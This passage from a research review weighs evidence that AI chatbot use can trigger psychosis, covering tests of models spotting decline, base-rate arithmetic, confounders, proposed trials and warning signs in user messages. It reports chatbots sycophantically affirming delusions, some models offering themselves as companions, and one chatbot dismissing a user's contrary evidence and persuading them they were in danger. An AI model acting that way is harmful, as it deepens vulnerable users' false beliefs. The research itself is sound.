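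On day 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested that the man might be ill. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did so on days 5 and 6, the two GPT-5.1 models after one and two weeks, and six others, including GPT-4o, after at least three weeks. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. As the man declined, these four responded with more emotional support and more psychological interpretation.

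Neither GPT-5.1 model ever advised the man to take a break from chatbots, even after it had begun to describe his experiences consistently as symptoms. Both offered themselves as companions instead. The three Claude 4.5 models advised a break on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. But Sterna and colleagues call Haiku 4.5's response premature, because on day 3 the man had described only mild oddities, which many healthy people also have.

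Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have changed some of these dates. Results also depend heavily on the test. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 12-message scripts that moved quickly from loneliness to a delusion and then to a harmful plan. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest by a wide margin, and suggested getting help in about three quarters of the replies where that was appropriate. Yet it was one of the four models that never recognised the slow decline, so a model that is good at spotting a crisis may still fail to notice that someone has been getting gradually worse for a month.

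Across all eight models in that earlier study, replies were also worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or the plan. People in a prodrome often only hint because they are not yet sure of the idea.

### From a bad reply to an ill person

A scripted test measures a chatbot's replies but cannot measure their effect on anyone, because the user's messages are written in advance. In a script about a man who becomes psychotic, his message on day 13 is the same whether the chatbot told him on day 12 that the adverts he keeps seeing are a coincidence or that they are a message.

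Simulated users who respond to the chatbot avoid this problem. In the simulations by Dohnány and colleagues, paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the simulated user's next message, and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's to a similar degree (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.45). But a language model was playing the user, and a real person can end the conversation, talk to someone else or get bored.

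Two of the studies did include simulated users without a mental health problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a model play healthy adults with the same six aims as the vulnerable users, and the chatbots' replies to the healthy adults were significantly less concerning than those to the vulnerable users. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a model imitate real Reddit users in 34-turn conversations. When it imitated people who had often posted in forums about paranoia, hallucinations or feelings of unreality, its language became more like the posts in those forums as the conversation went on. When it imitated people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering, the similarity to those posts stayed the same or decreased.

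Both results fit the idea that chatbots mostly amplify what users bring to them. But they are weak evidence that healthy people are safe, because a model told to play a healthy person will usually keep doing so. Nobody has shown that simulated users become ill as people do, or at all.

For chatbot use to precipitate a first psychotic episode in a healthy person, several things would have to happen beyond what these experiments show. First, the person would have to raise an unusual idea, or the chatbot would have to suggest one. Second, the chatbot's agreement would have to change what the person believed for longer than an afternoon. Third, the belief would have to survive strong evidence against it, which an ordinary opinion about a quarrel usually does not. The experiments on people support a small part of the second step. The tests on chatbots show that many models readily gave such agreement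 in 2025, and some did in 2026.

An ethical trial could come closer to an answer. Researchers could recruit people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and randomly give half of them a less sycophantic version or help to cut down. If paranoia and unusual beliefs then fell more in that half, this would be the first experimental evidence that heavy use affects psychotic symptoms. The trial of sleep therapy in British students also removed a suspected cause instead of adding one. Like that trial, this one would measure mild symptoms in many people, and it would need to be far larger to count first episodes of psychosis.

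## Could chance, or the illness itself, explain the link?

Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mental health, many people would have a first episode of psychosis while using one, because so many people use them. Others may use a chatbot heavily because they are already becoming ill. Lost sleep or stress could also lead to both heavy use and illness. Any of these could produce cases that look like the reported ones.

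### How many cases coincidence would produce

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled 44 estimates of how often psychotic disorders begin in adults under 65. The average was 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). If those users fall ill at the average rate, the expected number is:

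900,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 239,000 new cases a year

With the one billion users that ChatGPT had by September, it would be 266,000.

The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the rates in individual studies ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study. Those rates would give 57,000 and 810,000 cases among 900 million people. About 79% of the studies in the review came from Europe, and only a few came from Latin America or the Middle East. Yet more than half of ChatGPT's users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

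The rate of first psychotic episodes also varies with age. In one multinational study that Jongsma and colleagues cite, it was 44.2 per 100,000 people a year at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that ChatGPT's users tend to be young. If 300 million of them were aged 18 to 24, that group alone would have about 133,000 first episodes a year.

Most of these people would use a chatbot only now and then, whereas the reported cases usually involve hours of conversation a day. If 1% of users, or nine million people, talk to ChatGPT that much, about 2,400 of them would develop psychosis each year at the average rate, and about 4,000 at the rate for young adults. Perhaps half would have no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, as in first episodes generally. Chance alone would therefore produce 1,200 to 2,000 cases of psychosis a year among heavy chatbot users with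 no psychiatric history.

That is far more than the handful of detailed clinical reports, the 28 cases at Vanderbilt or the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, so the number of known cases is not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. A chat log full of delusions is not evidence either, because someone who becomes psychotic while spending hours a day with a chatbot will probably tell it about their new beliefs, and a sycophantic chatbot will probably agree.

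But the calculation assumes that chatbots are harmless, so it can't show that they are. If heavy use raised the risk by half, it would add about 1,200 cases a year among those nine million people, and nobody would notice the extra cases among the rest.

Researchers could also test for chance by checking when episodes begin. If heavy use and psychosis coincide only by accident, an episode is as likely to begin in the month before heavy use starts as in the month after. A cluster of episodes just after heavy use starts would need another explanation.

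### When the illness drives the use

Reverse causation could produce such a cluster. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in the early stages of a first episode often type their strange experiences into a search engine, and that chatbots are now replacing search engines for many questions. If their families notice the illness only after weeks of such questions, the chatbot use will seem to have come first.

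The best data on whether people prone to psychosis use chatbots more come from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 51 people who skipped too many questions or failed an attention check. The remaining 952 filled in a 21-item questionnaire about early psychotic symptoms and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux classed 267 of them (28%) as at elevated risk of psychosis.

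The elevated-risk group was no more likely than the low-risk group to have tried a chatbot (about 90% against 88%), but used chatbots more often. Among those who had used one, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group did so several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group (odds ratio 2.56, 95% CI 1.71 to 3.83). The elevated-risk group was also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations a day. The groups did not clearly differ in the share whose sessions typically lasted more than half an hour (13.3% against 10.4%), although the paper's abstract lists long sessions among the differences. Session length matters because the reported cases typically involve long conversations.

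The elevated-risk group also had closer relationships with chatbots. Of that group, 46.5% regarded a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of the low-risk group, and about half regarded one as a friend.

Buck and Maheux then asked about 16 delusion-like experiences involving AI. Depending on the statement, 13.3% to 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. The table paraphrases some of the statements.

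| Statement | Elevated risk (241 users) | Low risk (605 users) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |
| AI can show that I am a special or powerful person | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI tells me things that only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| AI helps me make sense of secret messages meant for me | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| I have found hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
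| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Others are using AI to harm me | 13.7% | 2.8% |

Many of the people who agreed were probably not deluded, since plenty of healthy people think powerful companies want to use AI to control the world. The two questionnaires also overlap in content, so a person who tends to have suspicious thoughts or agree with odd statements would score highly on both.

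The risk questionnaire is a rough screening tool and doesn't diagnose anything. Only about 44 in 100,000 people of this age develop psychosis in a year, and more than 600 times that proportion had a high score. The survey therefore mainly measures mild symptoms.

The main limitation is that Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once. They say their data can't show whether emerging symptoms lead people to use chatbots more, frequent use worsens symptoms, or loneliness leads to both. The similar rates of ever having used a chatbot count against the idea, which few people had proposed, that merely trying one causes symptoms.

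A second survey of the same people a year later would be much more informative. If symptoms increase chatbot use, people with high symptom scores in the first survey should use chatbots more by the second. If chatbot use causes symptoms, heavy users with low scores at first should develop more symptoms than light users with the same scores. Cohort studies of cannabis found evidence of effects in both directions, and the same could be true of chatbots.

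The Vanderbilt records also suggest that many patients had earlier problems. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that 25 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had taken psychiatric medication. Since 17 of the 28 were in their first episode, at least 14 of those 17 must have taken it. Some may have first received medication for the episode itself, so this does not prove that they were ill before it.

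### Rival causes and intermediate steps

Many of the reported cases involve lost sleep, drug use, stress or isolation. Any of these could be a confounder, which leads to both the heavy chatbot use and the psychosis, or a mediator, which results from the chatbot use and in turn leads to the psychosis. A confounder would be a reason to doubt that the chatbot caused the psychosis, while a mediator would explain how it did.

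Lost sleep could lead to both chatbot use and psychosis, or it could be a step between them. A nurse who can't sleep after a run of night shifts may pass the time with a chatbot and then become psychotic, in which case her earlier sleeplessness could explain both. If she had been sleeping well until she began staying up to talk to the chatbot, the lost sleep would be a step between the chatbot use and the psychosis. In Ms. A's case it was probably both, because she lost sleep before she opened ChatGPT and again while using it.

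The distinction affects how researchers should analyse their data. They usually deal with a confounder by comparing people who are alike in that respect, such as heavy and light users who sleep equally badly. But if the chatbot keeps the heavy users awake, this comparison hides any harm that comes from lost sleep. If heavy use raised the risk of psychosis only by reducing sleep, heavy users would appear no worse off than light users who slept as little. To avoid this, researchers should measure sleep before heavy use begins and adjust only for that earlier measurement.

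Stimulants are usually a rival explanation, because people rarely take them as a result of using a chatbot. An exception would be someone who takes them to keep working with a chatbot through the night. Stimulants can also make a person talkative and wakeful, which could lead to long conversations.

Stress often comes first as well. Kumari and Otermans (*Chatbot psychosis*, 2026) argue that loneliness, low self-esteem and stress probably make some people more likely to use chatbots extensively and then to develop delusions. If so, stress leads to the heavy use, but the use may still contribute to the illness. A bereaved man who became psychotic after heavy use might have coped without the chatbot, or he might have become psychotic anyway.

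Isolation is the hardest factor to classify because it may lead someone to use a chatbot or result from heavy use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as changes that may precede a breakdown. These changes could contribute to psychosis or be its first signs, and a clinician who meets the patient afterwards may not be able to tell which.

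An episode can need more than one cause, so finding another cause does not always rule out the chatbot. Perhaps neither ChatGPT nor the combination of the stimulant and lost sleep would have made Ms. A psychotic on its own. If so, both precipitated her first episode, since it would not have happened without both.

### How chatbots score as a trigger

The table rates chatbot use on the four criteria used earlier for the established triggers, plus a fifth. The fifth is whether cases become more common after the release of a more sycophantic model, as they should if agreeable chatbots cause psychosis. A similar comparison in cannabis research shows that stronger cannabis has a stronger link with psychosis.

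| Criterion | Rating | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Weak | Heavy use came before the first noticed symptoms in some cases | Early symptoms often go unnoticed, and in other cases the illness came first |
| Dose-response | Weak | Young adults who use chatbots several times a day have more symptoms | One survey at one time; no clear link with long sessions |
| Experiment | None for psychosis | Sycophantic replies made people more certain of ordinary opinions | No trial has measured paranoia or delusions |
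| Plausibility | Moderate | Chatbots confirm false beliefs, and heavy use can cost people sleep | Nobody has followed these steps from start to finish in a healthy person |
| Clustering | Weak | Most Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o | More people were using chatbots, and staff were more aware of the problem |

These ratings are much lower than those for cannabis, stimulants, sleep loss or childbirth. They are closest to the ratings for social isolation, which also has a plausible mechanism but may be an early sign of illness. The chatbot ratings may be low partly because researchers have had only about four years to study ChatGPT, compared with decades for cannabis and isolation.

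The evidence on clustering is weakened by the dates in the Vanderbilt study, which are when staff wrote about a patient's chatbot use. The psychosis could have begun months earlier. Ms. A relapsed while using GPT-5, which she had found harder to manipulate. Her case is weak evidence that a less agreeable model does not prevent psychosis in someone who is already vulnerable.

A better test may be possible because OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 for paying customers only. If GPT-4o carried a higher risk, new cases should have fallen sooner among free users than among paying customers who went back to GPT-4o. The two groups differ in other ways, so researchers would need to compare how the number of cases changed within each group, not just the totals.

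### What the experts think, and what would prove them wrong

Østergaard is the most confident that chatbots play a causal role. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but added that his opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it. He was talking about people prone to mental illness, but he and the other psychiatrists who reported the Danish student's case have since extended the claim to people with little predisposition. He wants researchers to collect clinical case reports, interview patients, and measure volunteers' thoughts, moods and brain activity as they use a chatbot. If heavy users with no early symptoms fell ill no more often than similar light users, that would be strong evidence against his claim.

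Pierre and colleagues think that chatbots might trigger psychosis, mainly in people with other risk factors. In Augustin and colleagues' summary, these include lost sleep, drug use, a family history of psychosis, a tendency towards odd beliefs, and treating the chatbot as a godlike authority. Several well-documented cases without any of these factors would show that psychosis can occur without them, and the Danish man's case comes close to being one. If people with these risk factors became ill just as often without a chatbot, that would suggest that chatbots don't add to their risk.

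Karthik Sarma, who treated Ms. A alongside Pierre, is more sceptical. UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* reports that he thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he acknowledges that nobody knows for sure. He does think a chatbot might bring an episode on sooner, which would still make it a trigger in the sense used here.

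John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis, although he accepts that overusing them can do so in predisposed people. His view would be hard to defend if hospitals asked every patient with a first episode of psychosis about chatbot use and found that, say, one in ten had been well until shortly after they started using chatbots heavily.

Morrin and colleagues emphasise amplification, the idea that conversations with chatbots can strengthen psychotic thinking. Morrin later wrote with two colleagues that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and that nobody knows how many heavy users stay well (Augustin and colleagues). Amplification would be doubtful if patients whose chatbots questioned their delusions did no better than patients whose chatbots agreed with them. If a trial found that a less agreeable chatbot prevented first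 episodes of psychosis in healthy people, that would show that amplification is only part of the explanation.

These experts disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly talking about different people. Østergaard was certain about people who are prone to illness, while Torous is sceptical about people who are not. They also use different standards for what counts as common. If chatbots precipitated 1% of the 239,000 first episodes expected each year among ChatGPT's users, that would be about 2,400 people. A region with 350 first episodes a year would have three or four such cases, and many psychiatrists there would never see one.

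### A study that could decide the matter

The cheapest useful study would use chat logs. According to UCSF Magazine, Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's clinics to send in their conversations, and will compare them with what it knows about each patient's mental health. With dated logs from people who have had a first episode, researchers could compare each person's months of heavy use with their other months, as in the study of methamphetamine users.

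Suppose each log covers two years, including three months of heavy use. One episode in eight would begin in those three months if heavy use had no effect, and two in nine would if it doubled the risk. A study of about 105 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the researchers would still have to rule out reverse causation, since some patients would have used the chatbot heavily because they were becoming ill.

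A randomised trial would solve that problem by giving half of a group of heavy users a less agreeable chatbot. The participants would be young adults with no psychiatric diagnosis or clear early symptoms. Some would have an unnoticed prodrome, lose sleep or take drugs, but random assignment would spread them roughly evenly between the two groups. The researchers would use health records to count first episodes of psychosis in each group over the following year.

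The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups, and 7.85 is the constant that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes the less agreeable version removes all of the extra risk, so a real trial would need more people. For people with no psychiatric history, the table uses half the usual rate for young adults. The last row uses the equivalent formula for average questionnaire scores.

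| Outcome | Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| First episode, all young heavy users | 44 against 88 per 100,000 | 53,000 |
| First episode, all young heavy users | 44 against 66 per 100,000 | 178,000 |
| First episode, no psychiatric history | 22 against 44 per 100,000 | 107,000 |
| Paranoia score | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 |

The trial in people with no history would therefore need about 214,000 heavy users. If only 1% of users qualify, the researchers would have to screen more than 21 million people, which they could hardly do without a large developer's help. They would also need reliable health records. Denmark has excellent records but only about six million people, so the trial would have to run in several countries or last several years.

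The trial of paranoia scores is far easier, and a university could run it. A positive result would justify the cost of the larger trial.

Even the larger trial would test only the effect of the chatbot's replies. Both groups would spend the same hours online, so even if first episodes were equally common in both, heavy use could still cause psychosis by keeping people awake or away from their friends. A third group, whose chatbot stopped answering between midnight and 6 a.m., would help test whether lost sleep was responsible.

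## Which signals from a user could a model reasonably watch for?

Noticing early that a user is becoming psychotic would be useful whether or not the chatbot is helping to cause the illness. Nobody has tested a list of warning signs on chatbot users with no psychiatric history. Candidate signs come from case reports, the chat logs of people who were harmed, and older research on social-media messages, search histories and recorded speech.

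A useful signal must be more common in people who are becoming ill than in healthy users, appear before the crisis, and be visible to the model or the company. The table groups the candidate signals and gives an invented example message for each.

| Group | Signal | Example message | What is needed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Special mission | "I'm the only one who can stop the war." | One message |
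| Content | Hidden messages | "The newsreader wore green again. That was for me." | One message |
| Content | Conscious or divine chatbot | "You woke up when I spoke to you, and now you guide me." | One message |
| Change | Rising certainty | "Last week I wondered. Now I know." | Usually memory |
| Change | Narrowing topics | "Forget the essay. Back to the pattern." | Memory |
| Change | Dismissal of doubters | "My sister says I need help. She's in on it." | One conversation |
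| Change | Plans to act | "I've resigned. I fly to Geneva tomorrow to warn them." | One message |
| State | Nights without sleep | "Third night awake and I've never felt better." | The user must mention it |
| State | Racing ideas | "I can't type fast enough, it all connects." | One conversation |
| State | Stopped medication | "I threw the tablets away. They block the signal." | The user must mention it |
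| State | Recent loss | "Dad died in March. Can you reach him?" | The user must mention it |
| Use | All-night sessions | "It's getting light again. Keep going." | Account data |
| Use | Rising volume | "I talk to you all day now." | Account data |
| Use | Withdrawal from people | "I've stopped answering my friends." | The user must mention it |
| Language | Loosened writing | "The clock is blue, so the river owes me Tuesday." | One conversation |
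| Language | Pressured writing | "and the tides and the banks and it's all one thing and I must tell them now" | One conversation, ideally with times |

### Unusual beliefs

Unusual beliefs are the most direct sign. Among the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, six developed rituals, four felt they had supernatural powers, three felt watched, and two wanted to report their discoveries to authorities. One person invented a special greeting to check they were still talking to the same chatbot, and later came to believe they were being watched.

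Believing that the chatbot is conscious is a weaker sign. All 19 people treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but many healthy users may do the same. Moore and colleagues warn that their list of features describes these logs and is not a way to tell delusional conversations from others.

Unusual beliefs about AI also occur in people at low risk of psychosis. In Buck and Maheux's survey, nearly one in ten low-risk chatbot users agreed that AI can show they are a special or powerful person.

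Fiction is another source of confusion. One of the 19 people began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. The early messages would have looked like ordinary fiction writing. Pierre and colleagues list a willingness to suspend disbelief among the possible risk factors, so a model may still need to watch for warning signs during role-play.

Language models can recognise delusional content fairly well when the likely content is roughly known in advance. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 122 recordings by people with persecutory ideas. The models' majority vote scored 0.87 out of 1 for detecting whether a recording contained a delusion, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But all the speakers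 had persecutory ideas, so the score doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag a healthy speaker.

People also find delusions hard to identify. The two psychologists who labelled the recordings agreed only 62% of the time on whether a delusion was present, and a third person settled their disagreements. When Aquilina and colleagues asked trained raters to judge simulated messages, the raters matched the intended labels less well for delusions than for distress (kappa 0.57 versus 0.81).

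A clear delusion is a late sign, because the psychosis has already begun, but it could still be worth noticing. In *Prodromal symptoms and the duration of untreated psychosis*, the middle half of adult patients waited between 21 and 140 days after onset for treatment. In about three quarters of cases, therefore, a model that recognised the delusion on its first day would do so at least three weeks before treatment began.

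### Changes in a belief

Rising certainty should appear before a settled delusion, because people in a prodrome often still half doubt their odd ideas. One speaker in Chen and colleagues' recordings felt that people were looking them up online for things to use against them, but recognised that these thoughts were irrational. The psychologists labelled this persecutory. One language model rejected the label because the speaker had doubts, and a second model, which had agreed with the psychologists, changed its answer after the two debated it. A single recording can't show whether doubt is growing or fading. If the speaker stopped expressing doubt over the next month, that change would be more informative than the idea itself.

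How a user treats contrary evidence can change in the same way. One person in Moore and colleagues' study showed a chatbot articles and friends' opinions that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. A user who brings objections to a chatbot is still testing the belief, so it is a bad sign if they stop and start explaining why the doubters can't be trusted. Healthy people also dismiss critics, especially in politics and family quarrels, so the change matters most when the user makes the doubters part of the belief, as in the example of the sister.

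Some evidence from speech supports watching for narrowing topics. *Natural language processing in at-risk mental states* compared 60 people at risk of psychosis with 73 others, drawn from 4,500 residents of São Paulo. Returning to the same ideas and taking a long time to come back to the point were among the most informative features. However, the study measured these features in short speech samples, not as changes over weeks. Many healthy users also narrow their topics for a while because of an exam, a new hobby or a thesis.

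Plans to act are easy to see and probably much rarer than odd beliefs. One of the 19 people decided to notify space agencies about a supposed way of seeing into the future. Writing to an agency or a politician is ordinary behaviour, so a plan to do so is a warning sign only when it follows from the unusual belief. Such plans also tend to come late, when the person may be days from losing a job or being taken to hospital.

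No study has measured these changes in chatbot users before a first episode. The nearest evidence comes from private Facebook messages. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) collected messages from 79 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 74 with mood disorders and 70 healthy volunteers. They used messages the patients sent in the 18 months before their first psychiatric admission.

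A computer model using both messages and images could rank a random patient with schizophrenia or a related disorder above a random healthy volunteer 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With three months of data at a time, the figure was 70% for the period 12 to 15 months before admission and 69% for the final three months. Differences were therefore present more than a year before admission, but overall they did not grow as it approached.

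This pattern suggests that the model mostly detected stable differences between the groups rather than worsening illness. Some of those differences may be unrelated to illness. For example, 67% of the patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder were men, compared with 29% of the healthy volunteers, although Birnbaum and colleagues found no link between sex and word use within either group. A few features did change with time, and the differences between patients and volunteers in anger and swearing grew as admission approached.

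### Sleep, mood, medication and loss

Lost sleep has the best evidence of any signal in this group, because experiments show it can cause psychotic symptoms as well as accompany them. But students, new parents and shift workers often sleep badly and stay well. Going several nights with little sleep without feeling tired is a more specific sign, especially if the person also has racing thoughts, because this combination is typical of mania.

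These signs can appear very late. If Ms. A had mentioned her lost sleep, a model could have considered it alongside her belief about her dead brother, but it would have had only about a day to do so before she reached hospital.

A recent loss is a weak warning sign by itself, because bereavement is common and most bereaved people stay well. Even hearing or seeing the dead person does not reliably indicate illness. Asking a chatbot to imitate a dead parent's voice may be part of ordinary grief. It is more worrying if the user becomes convinced that the parent is communicating through the chatbot.

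Stopping psychiatric medication is mainly a warning sign of relapse, as in Ms. A's second episode. People with no psychiatric history usually have no such medication to stop, so this signal would rarely help them.

### Patterns of use

The closest evidence points against treating all-night sessions and rising use as warnings, though both seem like obvious ones. *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity* (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020) examined the Google search histories of 36 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 38 with mood disorders and 31 healthy volunteers. For the patients, it looked at the year before their first psychiatric admission.

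The healthy volunteers searched more than twice as often as the patients, and the patients' searches did not increase as admission approached. Over the whole year, patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder searched more between midnight and 6 a.m. than the volunteers, but they searched less at those hours in the last 24 weeks than earlier in the year. A system that flagged only a rise in night-time use would have missed this group.

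A second study, *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), focused on the four weeks before admission. Patients made an average of 193 searches, compared with 333 for healthy volunteers in a similar period, and the patients' searches were shorter. The best model identified 48% of the patients and wrongly flagged 14% of the volunteers. The two studies recruited from the same hospital over the same years and probably share many participants, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

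How much someone searches online may be a poor guide to how much they use a chatbot. Someone who loses the motivation to look things up might still talk to a chatbot for hours, and someone becoming manic might do much more of both. Buck and Maheux found more frequent chatbot use among people at elevated risk, but many healthy people now use chatbots throughout the working day.

Withdrawal from people is more informative than the number of hours spent with a chatbot. Pierre and colleagues name immersion in a chatbot at the expense of human company as a possible red flag. Withdrawal is also common in the prodrome, so it may appear months before a first episode. This would make it one of the earliest signals, but also one of the least specific, because depression, shyness and moving to a new city can also cause it.

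### The form of language

Researchers have long hoped to detect psychosis from disorganised language without judging what a person believes. They usually measure coherence, or how well one part of a text follows from another. A common method gives each word a position in a mathematical space, where words with related meanings are close together, and then measures the distance between words that are next to each other in the text.

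This method can fail on simple examples. In *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026) compared the sentence "A fox jumped over the tree" with the same words scrambled. The scrambled version scored higher for similarity between neighbouring words (0.194 against 0.160). They then tested 131 automated measures against human ratings of texts in English, Danish and Chinese. Only six tracked the ratings in all three languages, and only weakly.

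Human raters did better. When He and colleagues had people describe pictures aloud, raters found the speech of 29 first-episode patients clearly less coherent than that of healthy speakers. The difference was not significant for 18 people at high risk, but the group was too small to rule out a modest effect. So coherence may not fall noticeably until the illness has begun.

Findings from other studies differ on the high-risk stage. *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of people at risk. Three found lower coherence than in healthy people, one found higher, and another found that most people at risk were much like the healthy group. *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia* (2025) found only slightly lower coherence even in people who already have schizophrenia,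 too small a difference to easily tell patients from healthy speakers.

According to the review, language measures predicted who would become psychotic with 79% to 100% accuracy. The 100% figure comes from a study of 34 high-risk people, only five of whom became psychotic, so it could easily be due to chance. These studies also began with people whom clinicians had already identified as high-risk, and who are much more likely than ordinary chatbot users to become psychotic.

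Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, analysed 45-second recordings from 41 people in Singapore at high risk of psychosis, including 12 who became psychotic within a year. Those 12 spoke fewer words and hesitated more than people who recovered, but did not differ in coherence. A chatbot that receives only typed text can't detect hesitation in speech, although a voice system could.

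*Reduced speech coherence in psychosis-related social media forum posts* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2024) analysed more than a million Reddit posts and found that posts by users of forums about schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were less coherent. But using one of these forums doesn't mean that someone has the illness, and the users were not necessarily in a first episode.

Individual word types are no more consistent. Anger-related words became less common in the search histories one to two months before a first admission, whereas on Facebook they increasingly distinguished patients from volunteers. *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* found more words about anger, death and hearing in Facebook posts before a relapse, but everyone in that study already had a diagnosis. A word count that works in one setting could be misleading in another.

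Pressured writing might be more useful for detecting mania, since manic people tend to say more and jump between ideas, but none of these studies tested it in chatbot messages. Many healthy users also write in fragments, misspell words, dictate their messages or use a second language, so loosened writing would matter most as a marked change in someone who usually writes clearly. However, classical thought disorder was not prominent in the published chatbot cases.

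### What a model and a company can each see

Within one conversation, a model can detect the beliefs and plans a user describes, and anything the user mentions about sleep, medication or loss. It can also detect a change if the conversation is long enough. Its input does not include the time of day or the length of pauses between messages unless the developer adds them.

A model can detect many of the changes only if it has memory across conversations. Even among the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study, the median conversation had only 14 messages, although the longest had 5,067. A belief could grow over dozens of short conversations that each seem only slightly odd. Stored memories can also omit the most useful detail. If a system stores "the user is working on a new theory of physics" but not that the user doubted it in March, it can't detect that the doubt was gone by May.

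A model can detect some behaviour that spans conversations even if it has no memory of earlier ones. One of the 19 people repeatedly pasted a ritual message into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. A model could recognise the purpose of such a message the first time it received one.

The company that runs a chatbot can detect patterns that the model can't. OpenAI, for example, has a record of when each message was sent and which model replied, since both appear in the files that ChatGPT users can export. It could compare a user's hours, number of messages and session length with the same user's habits three months earlier. This would be better than comparing everyone with an average, because a night-shift nurse and an office worker keep different hours.

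Account data is also incomplete. Messages at 4 a.m. show that someone is awake, but a silent account could mean that they are asleep or just not using the chatbot. People share accounts, delete conversations and use more than one company's chatbot. Neither the model nor the company has access to what a family can observe, such as a son who has become unusually loud or has stopped coming to meals.

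### The signals in the Danish case

The Danish student showed several of these signals in the three months before he entered hospital. He first shared his diary with ChatGPT and began writing to it much more. His belief in a secret movement and his own role in it grew over the next four weeks, so both the belief and his rising certainty could have been visible about two months before admission, around the time his family first noticed a change. His plans to act appeared only in the final days before admission. A system that relied on lost sleep would have missed him because his smartwatch showed normal sleep on most nights, and one that relied on isolation might have missed him because he still had close relationships. The strongest signal was the combination of a grand personal belief, growing conviction and much heavier use, but a model without memory might have detected only part of it.

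### A ranked short list

This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has compared these signals in people with no psychiatric history. It places changes and combinations of signals above any single signal.

1. An unusual belief about the user's own role, power or danger becomes more certain over days or weeks, and the user begins to act on it. The growing certainty may be visible weeks before a crisis, while the actions usually come later.
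2. An unusual belief appears together with several nights of little sleep, high energy and racing ideas. This may leave only a day or two, but few healthy people show all of these at once.
3. The user returns to the same belief in most conversations, stops considering objections, and begins to distrust or avoid the people who raise them.
4. Use rises sharply above the person's own normal level while they withdraw from other people. Without an unusual belief, this could equally be depression, loneliness or a deadline.
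5. A single odd statement, a recent death, one sleepless night or a belief that the chatbot is conscious is weak evidence alone. Each is mainly a reason to notice what comes next.
6. Automated scores for coherence or word choice come last, because their results conflict between studies and they have not been tested on chatbot users before a first episode.

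## How accurate would detection be, and what should follow from a signal?

Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag people who are not becoming psychotic, because very few users become psychotic in any given week. A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how much harm it would do to someone flagged by mistake. A reply that declines to agree with a strange belief does very little harm to a healthy novelist, but a message to her mother could do a lot.

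### Why most flags would be wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are affected.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Suppose also that OpenAI's estimate is exactly right, so that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Among a million users:

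- 700 show signs, and the detector flags 630 of them;
- 999,300 do not, and the detector flags 9,993 of them.

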